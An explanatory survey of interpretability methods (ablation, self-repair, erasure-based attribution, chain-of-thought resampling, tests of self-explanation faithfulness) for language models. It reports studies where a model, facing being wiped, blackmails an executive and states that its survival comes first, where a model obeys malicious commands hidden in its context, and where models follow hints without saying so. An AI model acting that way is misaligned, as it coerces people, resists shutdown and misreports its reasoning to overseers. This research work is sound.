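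Instead of deleting the core, they changed its activation in steps. Let a be the activation for a statement, a′ the activation for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and m the average of the two. A dose λ sets the activation to

m + λ · (a − a′) / 2

so λ = 1 leaves it unchanged, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false, and λ = −1 swaps in the opposite signal. They found that the contribution of a later unit to the verdict follows a nearly straight line:

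contribution = own + γ · λ

If γ is negative, the unit supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). A unit that switched on only after the core had failed would have produced a bend in its response. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

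The dose formula also shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Zero ablation then corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and λ = 2 for the false one, which strengthens the signal beyond its normal level. Neither ablation removes the signal, and any compensation that follows will differ between the two statements.

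In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the names task followed the same law, all with negative slopes. A negative slope does not require a unit to oppose the core in the intact model, although Ahmad and colleagues describe counterweights as doing so. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −0.4 contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.0 at λ = 0, so its contribution is positive in both cases. The backup heads appear to fit this pattern. Gong and colleagues found that their direct contribution rose from 0.57 logits to 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

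The evidence for a fixed relation is good within this one true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, rather than sampling at random.

If much of self-repair consists of later components erasing less once their target is removed, small ablation scores are less misleading than they seem. In the example of the head that adds x and the neuron that subtracts 0.7x, the neuron is responding to the head. The head's net influence in the intact model is therefore 0.3x, and its direct effect overstates that influence. The more serious error arises when a component that was contributing little takes over after the ablation.

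### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources of compensation separately on the names task. They removed heads that copy the right name and split the result into

loss in the output = lost direct contribution − release − backup − normalisation

Release is the weakening of later heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and backup is the net change in all the remaining heads and feed-forward layers. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation, with 0.32 from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation.

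In a comparison of six Pythia models at the same lost contribution of 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. One reason is that the small model had more suppression to release. Before the removal, it suppressed the right name by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its lead, while the large model suppressed it by only 0.2.

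If total effect were the only measure, the same amount of lost contribution would look irrelevant in the small model and important in the large one. But model size does not reliably predict the amount of self-repair. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% at its middle layers, though researchers ablated whole layers and used factual prompts there.

Compensation also followed a milder intervention, so self-repair is not just an artefact of setting outputs to zero. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to four bits. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the lead fell by only 0.54.

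### Recovery from corrupted tokens

Most work on self-repair removes model components, but Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input. They trained two small transformers, with attention but no feed-forward networks, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They then corrupted 10% to 90% of the numbers, always leaving the last one intact, and checked whether the models still predicted the right next number. They also tested five language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions in which they had corrupted 10% to 100% of the text by deleting words, replacing them with function words, misspelling them or inserting irrelevant sentences.

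When zeros replaced some of the numbers, the ten-layer model was still right 94.9% of the time at a corruption rate of 10%, 67.0% at 30% and 22.6% at 50%. Most single numbers would therefore get a leave-one-out score close to zero. Redundancy could explain much of this, because in a sequence with a constant step, the model can work out the step from any two intact neighbours and continue from the last number without reconstructing the ones that were replaced.

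Garg and Beck ran the model on the corrupted input but, at one layer, replaced the vectors at either the corrupted or the clean positions with those from the clean run. They measured the average absolute change in the correct answer's logit per position. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring the corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of restoring the clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the clean positions had the larger effect, and eventually almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed a similar shift.

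This pattern shows where the difference between the two runs spreads, but it is weak evidence of repair because attention carries information from corrupted positions to later ones whether or not the model recovers, and an absolute change may help or harm.

Garg and Beck also disabled attention heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to all tokens so far. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten layers.

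| Numbers corrupted | No heads disabled (%) | All eight heads of one layer disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 22.5 |

No single layer was indispensable in the first row, because if disabling one had reduced accuracy to zero, the average could not have exceeded 90%. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery draws on the accumulated residual stream rather than any single specialised head. But nine layers were still working normally in every test, and the result would be the same if several layers could each support recovery on their own. Disabling heads in several layers at once would be a better test. The models had also trained with 10% dropout, so although they had seen only clean sequences, they had been trained to work with missing activations.

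Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as related to, but distinct from, self-repair after ablation. They did not measure how the direct effects of later components changed, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is self-repair and how much is redundancy.

They also found that a simple classifier reading only the first layer of a language model could distinguish corrupted science questions from clean ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Information that the text has been altered is therefore available to every later layer. After further training on half-corrupted sequences, the ten-layer model's accuracy dropped to 50% at a corruption rate of 90%, rather than 40%, and stayed above 99% on clean sequences. Erasure scores for single numbers would probably be lower after this training.

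### Removing several parts together

The most direct way to expose a backup is to remove it together with the component it backs up. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

To find backups that nobody has identified yet, they remove a known set of components, S, and then test each remaining component u:

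growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is missing − effect of removing u when S is present

Measuring components one at a time in the intact model can provably fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, the self-repairing f in the toy equations outputs 0 as long as x is present, just like a component that never does anything.

The method separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing more components might make everything more fragile, so Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth. The AUC fell to 0.40, which shows that the result depended on removing the right heads. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Growth agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12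 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The same calculation works for tokens. In the invented film review, deleting "moving" from the full sentence lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04. With "superb" already deleted, deleting "moving" lowers it by 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33. The 0.29 increase suggests that each word can substitute for the other. In a sentence of 20 tokens, pairing one token of interest with each of the others takes 19 further runs, compared with 190 for all possible pairs.

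However, it would miss a case in which any one of three adjectives is enough, because removing two changes little. Each extra deletion also makes the text stranger, which may account for some of the 0.33. A useful control, modelled on the one by Gong and colleagues, is to delete some other word first and check that the score of "moving" does not grow as much.

### Freezing later components

Another remedy is to store the outputs of later components during the original run and restore them after the ablation, so that those components cannot compensate. When Gong and colleagues froze the known backups, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. This is good evidence that the backups' reaction causally supports the output. But without freezing, their direct contribution had grown by 1.11 logits, about twice as much, so other components presumably reacted to the freezing as well.

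Gupta and colleagues show more clearly that freezing is not a neutral correction. The table gives their results in logits for three Pythia models.

| Model | Lost direct contribution | Loss in the output | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

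In the smallest model, freezing both groups makes the measured loss almost exactly equal to the contribution that the ablation removed. In the 2.8B model, the loss is twice that contribution. The researchers selected the backup heads because they responded helpfully, so any harmful reactions elsewhere remained. The frozen outputs also reach later components alongside altered ones, in combinations that no real input would produce. Partial freezing can therefore show that certain reactions matter, but does not reliably recover the size of the original contribution.

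Freezing every later component leaves only the direct effect, which cannot measure the importance of most input tokens. A token before the last position can influence the prediction only through attention heads, so if they all keep their original outputs, erasing the token changes nothing, however much the model relied on it. The same problem arises with early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that these have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work by supplying information to later layers.

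For tokens, freezing only the attention weights makes more sense, as in the erasure variant described earlier. In the example with "superb" and "moving", the head's output would then fall by the full 0.6 that "superb" had contributed, instead of by 0.15.

### Unnecessary and unused

Reporting direct and total effects together costs little and rules out some mistakes:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
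|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component contributes directly, and little compensates for its loss |
| Large | Small | Later components erase its contribution or replace it |
| Small | Large | The component works through later ones |
| Small | Small | The component is unused, is a dormant backup, or has effects that cancel out |

The second and fourth rows are ambiguous from the two numbers alone. An experimenter can resolve the second row by checking what the later components contributed in the intact model, which distinguishes erasure from self-repair. Resolving the fourth row requires joint removal.

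A small total effect needs no correction when the question is only whether the output survives the removal that the experimenter carried out. An engineer needs to know this before deleting a single head to save memory. But the result does not show that the engineer can delete two such heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers were nearly dispensable only as long as the backup heads were there.

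Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair may do little harm to circuit searches, which only have to separate important components from unimportant ones. Importance is concentrated in a few components and repair is usually incomplete, so the important ones still tend to stand out. This reasoning is weaker for borderline components, and it does not hold for the name movers, whose joint removal reduced the lead by only 5%.

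A model may have used a token even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Suppose an auditor deletes the word "female" from a loan application and the decision stays the same. The word was not necessary for that decision, but the model may have used it when it was present and inferred gender from the applicant's first name when it was deleted. To find out whether gender affects the decision, the auditor has to change the word, the name and any pronouns together.

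## Removing passages and reasoning steps in generated text

Free text is harder to compare before and after changing a word in the input than a single answer, such as a loan decision. A model usually samples each token from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt produces different texts on different runs. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change early in an answer can change everything after it. Because prompts and answers are long, experimenters tend to remove whole sentences or documents instead of tokens.

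To measure the effect of a removal, they can generate new responses to both prompts and compare the two collections. They can also keep the original response R and compute how much less likely it has become. This takes far less computing, because the model only has to read the text once:

log p(R | prompt) = Σ_t log p(r_t | prompt, r_1, …, r_{t−1})

But the model predicts every token in this sum from the earlier part of the response as well as the prompt. If a response names Canberra twice and an experimenter deletes the only sentence in the prompt that mentions the city, the first "Canberra" becomes unlikely. The model can still copy the second from the response itself, so the second mention appears not to depend on the prompt.

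### Comparing many answers from a closed model

Many models are black boxes to outsiders, who can read the answers but not the internal values and sometimes not even the probabilities. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method that needs only repeated answers:

1. Swap one token for a close neighbour, meaning a token with a similar embedding.
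2. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt and another set to the altered one.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, so that two wordings of the same advice end up close together.
4. Compute the energy distance between the sets, E = 2A − B − C, and a p-value.
5. Average the results over several neighbours and over every place where the token occurs.

Here A is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, B the average distance between two original answers, and C between two altered ones. (Rauba and colleagues write the formula with similarities, which reverses the sign.)

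Single answers are not enough to measure the effect of an edit. Suppose a medical prompt leads to "radiation" in 60% of answers and "surgery" in 40%, and swapping one word reverses these shares. Let the distance be 0 if two answers agree and 1 if they don't. Two answers to the same prompt differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, while an original and an altered answer differ 52% of the time, so comparing one answer from each prompt reveals almost nothing about the swap's effect. With enough samples, the energy distance is 2 × 0.52 − 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.08, compared with 0 if the swap had no effect.

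The method deletes nothing, so it leaves no gap in the text. But it measures sensitivity to small changes in wording, which is narrower than importance. Swapping "superb" for "excellent" should not change a verdict, even one that rests entirely on that word. Neighbours in embedding space also vary in closeness, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge.

Rauba and colleagues rely mostly on illustrative examples. In a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rank correlations between the word scores of seven models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They take this as a sign that the method detects real differences between models, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Comparing two separate runs on one model would help to tell these explanations apart.

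### Deleting random sets of sentences

When a model answers from documents in its prompt, users may want to know which passages led to a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call identifying these passages context attribution. They distinguish a source that caused a statement from one that supports it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it.

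ContextCite divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and deletes a random set of them, giving each an even chance of staying. It then computes the probability p that the model assigns to its original response, and converts p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). After a number of such runs it fits a linear model:

logit ≈ b + w_1 · v_1 + w_2 · v_2 + … + w_d · v_d

where v_i is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it went. The weight w_i is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also saves runs. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

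Random deletion also copes better with redundancy than leave-one-out does, up to a point. Suppose m sentences state the same fact, and the logit is 2 if at least one of them is present and −2 if all are missing. For two or more copies, every leave-one-out score is 0. In a random subset, one copy makes a difference only if the other m − 1 have gone, so its weight before any shrinkage is

w = 4 · (1/2)^(m−1)

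which gives 2 for two copies, 1 for three and 0.25 for five. LASSO may well reduce the last of these to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that context attribution would reveal a statement drawn from the model's training by assigning it to no part of the context. A fact that the context repeats often enough could produce the same empty result.

On question answering and news summaries with two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of semantic similarity. However, both tests replace removed text the same way ContextCite does, and one also uses random subsets like those ContextCite's linear model learned from. Stronger evidence comes from cases where a model obeyed a malicious command hidden in the context. ContextCite ranked the command as the most influential source in more than 95% of them. These cases are easy, though, because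 the command is a single strong cause with no duplicate.

### Whether other models give the same scores

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether an open model can stand in for a closed one, and their results also bear on the choice between sentences and words. They used classification, mainly yes-or-no questions about a passage, because the difference between two answers' log-probabilities has a simple geometric meaning. Let z be the final vector in the model and v the direction that separates "yes" from "no". The log-odds are z · v, so if deleting some text changes z by Δz, the attribution is

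Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

For a given model and question type, ‖v‖ is fixed, so an attribution depends on how much the deletion changes the final vector and how closely that change aligns with the answer direction v. If ‖v‖ = 1, a change of size 10 with a cosine of 0.02 shifts the log-odds by 0.2, while a change of size 1 with a cosine of 0.4 shifts them by 0.4.

The researchers compared eleven models from four families and measured agreement with r², the squared correlation. The table gives medians over pairs of models. The last two rows require access to the internal vectors, so they include only open models.

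| Quantity compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Size of the disturbance | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Alignment with the answer | 0.201 | 0.019 |

The models largely agreed on which deletions were disruptive but not on which way those deletions pushed the answer. For single words, the models barely agreed on alignment. Most cosines were close to zero, so a slight difference between two models could reverse the sign of an effect. With a disturbance of size 10, changing the cosine from 0.02 to −0.02 turns a gain of 0.2 into a loss of 0.2.

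For sentences, shuffled scores gave an r² of 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so 0.451 is well above chance and measurement noise alone does not explain the shortfall. The figure for words is about as low as the one for shuffled sentences, although the chance level for words may be different. Word scores may still be right for the model that produced them, since two models may rely on different words. But the low figure is consistent with Hase and colleagues' concern about unlearned reactions to odd inputs, because removing a word usually leaves a text odder than removing a sentence does.

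The averages combine very different results across questions. When one piece of text strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 47% otherwise. Choosing the sentence with the most word overlap was correct for 63% of the first group of questions, and chance would give 29%.

### Three ways to remove a reasoning step

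Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they read their own text as input. An experimenter who removes a step has to decide what to do with the text after it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tried both keeping that text and having the model rewrite it. AttriCoT, a method by Wei and colleagues that takes less compute, keeps it.

| Design | The sentence under test | The later text | What the experimenter measures |
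|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking (Bogdan and colleagues) | Stays, but later tokens cannot attend to it | Stays | Shift in the probabilities of each later token |
| Deletion (Wei and colleagues) | Disappears | Stays | Fall in the log-probability of each later sentence |
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | Gives way to a new sentence from the model | The model writes it again, 100 times | Shift in the distribution of final answers |

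Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. To resample sentence S, they restarted the model 100 times just before S and 100 times just after it. Often the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, which says little about S, so they kept only the runs whose new sentence T had a clearly different meaning:

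importance(S) = KL[ answers when T replaces S ‖ answers with S ]

If 40% of runs end in the right answer without S and 90% with it, and all the others end in the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75.

In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four, which gives 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified that sentence as pivotal. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed the sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation that followed from it.

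The two tests also ranked kinds of sentence differently. Calculations mattered most under forced answering, while plans and changes of mind mattered most under resampling. This is probably because once a plan is in place, the model will nearly always carry out the calculation anyway. "17 × 3 = 51" can therefore have a low resampling score even if the answer depends on the number 51.

Blocking comes closer to measuring a direct effect, since the later text cannot change in response. But Bogdan and colleagues concede that it forces the model to process unfamiliar inputs, so they checked it against resampling. The two measures of one sentence's effect on another had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues call these values substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. Those are fair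 reasons to expect a low correlation, but they also make the correlation weak evidence that blocking is free of artefacts.

AttriCoT deletes each sentence of the question and the reasoning in turn, then records how the average log-probability per token changes in every later sentence. It fits a linear model to these changes and uses the coefficients as scores. In the default version, each run deletes only one sentence, so without regularisation a sentence's coefficient equals its leave-one-out score. Adding an equal number of runs with two sentences deleted barely helped, and a linear model could not represent two interchangeable steps anyway.

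AttriCoT takes considerably less computation than resampling. For a 144-sentence solution, AttriCoT processes the text about 150 times, while resampling generates 14,400 new continuations, or very roughly 30 million tokens.

Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores by deleting up to a fifth of the earlier sentences in order of importance and measuring the area under the resulting curve. On school mathematics problems with a Llama-based reasoning model, AttriCoT scored 231 and blocking 196. This test also uses the same replacement as AttriCoT, so the lead is weak evidence that AttriCoT is more faithful. On logic puzzles, blocking scored slightly higher with one model (292.4 against 291.7).

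Both fixed-text designs can underestimate a sentence's importance because later sentences often repeat earlier ones. If one sentence works out that the base-16 number 66666 is 419,430 in decimal and the next repeats the result, hiding the calculation leaves the result visible, so the calculation will seem to have little effect on the rest of the solution.

### Sentences the model could have written

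Another advantage of resampling is that the model itself writes the replacement. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They used a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. They selected chains of thought that ended in blackmail and inserted sentences that might prevent it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

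Some of the imported sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers resampled sentences by letting the model continue from the same point many times and picking continuations with the desired meaning. The effects of the imported sentences on the blackmail rate clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

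Choosing a run in which the model wrote a given sentence is equivalent to inserting that sentence, because a language model's next token depends only on the text so far. Picking continuations therefore can't introduce a bias from runs that were already heading elsewhere when the model expressed doubt. However, resampled and handwritten sentences can differ in content. The resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to a specific idea in the preceding text, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit anywhere. The larger effects of resampled sentences may come from this relevance as much as from how natural they are for the model. High probability alone is probably not the explanation, since sentences that an automated agent composed with access to the model's log-probabilities still did worse than resampled ones.

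Macar and colleagues also classified how the text right after each insertion reacted, and repeated the experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: change of plan (%) | Mathematics: no effect (%) | Mathematics: change of plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
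| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but hardly changed the outcome. The model apparently incorporated the objection but later returned to its original plan, much as later components can restore an output after an ablation. In mathematics, by contrast, handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The finding that artificial edits are weak therefore does not hold for every task.

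### Conclusions with several routes

A model may also write a removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stops reappearing, and call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They compute importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears in the rest of the reasoning. Statements of self-preservation, such as declaring that survival comes first, stopped reappearing after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan were more important.

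The rule for choosing runs creates its own problem because it depends on text written after the intervention. A run that never again mentions a plan to threaten the executive is very likely a run without blackmail, so part of the high score for planning comes from the selection. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain by selection, but it could be due to redundancy, since the emails about the wipe are still in the prompt and a model can act on them without stating the motive. The result is good evidence that the statements about self-preservation were dispensable, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part. Macar and colleagues describe the result as suggestive, not definitive.

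Resampling cannot correct for this kind of overdetermination, which Bogdan and colleagues list as an open problem with their method. Suppose the model could also have solved the base-16 problem by noticing that the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. If both routes succeed 95% of the time, resampling the sentence that starts the decimal conversion gives an importance of 0, even though the written solution depended on that conversion. Deleting the sentence while holding the later text fixed could still detect the dependence.

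Influence can also be too spread out for any single removal to reveal it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor favours option B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. When they added more and more of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. Removing one sentence at a time would make each seem to have almost no effect, even though together they biased the answer.

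### Checking a model's own explanation

Erasure can also check a model's explanations of its own answers. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ask a model to classify a text and then to list the words it needs to do so. They replace those words with "[REDACTED]" and ask the model to classify the text again in a new session, where it cannot see its earlier answer. The prompt explains the marker and allows the answer "unknown". If the model can no longer classify the text, they count the explanation as faithful. In a variant, the model redacts the text itself.

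The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. On film reviews, Mistral's lists of words did far better than those of any other model tested. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters passed mainly on a simple reasoning puzzle and on a test of whether one text follows from another. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust such explanations in general. They add that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, since a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

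Their defence of the marker is less convincing. Redacting words from a list gave similar results to having the model write the redacted text itself, which they take as evidence that redaction causes no trouble. But text that a model writes on request can still be unusual input for it. Both versions also contain the same marker, so they could share the same fault. A useful control would be to redact an equal number of random words, since random removals sometimes did more damage than chosen ones in ICE's tests on written reasoning.

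The confounds can mislead in both directions. Suppose that a model calls a film review positive and names "superb" as the reason.

| Confound | A true report looks false | A false report looks true |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Gaps push the model towards "positive", so its answer survives the loss of "superb" | The model answers "unknown" whenever it sees a marker, whichever word is missing |
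| Replacement value | The new word is "excellent", and the answer stays the same | The new word is "dreadful", which changes the answer even if the model had ignored "superb" |
| Retraining | The new model learns to use "moving" instead | The new model needs "superb", although the original model did not use it |
| Redundancy or self-repair | "Moving" is enough to keep the answer positive | The model denies using an applicant's gender, and deleting the word changes nothing because the first name reveals it |
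| Random variation | The answer would usually change, but not on this run | The answer changes by chance |

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may disregard the text and answer from its own knowledge, so that masking words changes nothing. If the model did this from the start, its report that "superb" mattered was false, and the test is right to reject it. The test is wrong if the model used "superb" when it was present and relied on its knowledge of the film only after the word was masked.

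Later work tries to make explanations more faithful as well as test them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) relies mainly on the check by Madsen and colleagues. A model trained against any such check may learn to predict what erasure will do to its answers, including the artefacts. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one detail of a prompt and calls an explanation faithful if it mentions the detail when the decision changed and omits it when the decision stayed the same. It argues that the detail is the only controlled difference, so any change in behaviour must come from it. This is not quite true with random sampling. In the earlier medical example, two answers to identical prompts differed 48% of the time. The definition also penalises a model that correctly mentions a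 detail it used but did not need.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) remove the concepts that the model's explanation did not cite as influences, then query the model again, so that those concepts can no longer affect the answer unnoticed. On two datasets and two measures, this produced more faithful explanations than prompting did. However, the improved explanation is for the model's answer on the reduced text, so it may not describe how the model reached its original answer.

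One can also ask the model to rank its own reasoning steps. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, a Llama-based model scored 231 with AttriCoT, 89 with its own ranking, and 107 with its own ranking after seeing an example. A much larger model's ranking of the same steps scored 136. The main comparison has no random ranking, so it is unclear whether 89 is better than chance.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations without erasure. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate. The related questions can be ordinary text, which avoids the gaps and markers that erasure leaves. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation also controls for what the observer would have guessed anyway. Redundancy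 remains a difficulty. If a model explains its verdict on a review by saying "I relied on 'superb'", an observer would expect a different verdict on the review without that word, but another word in the review, such as "moving", may keep the verdict the same.
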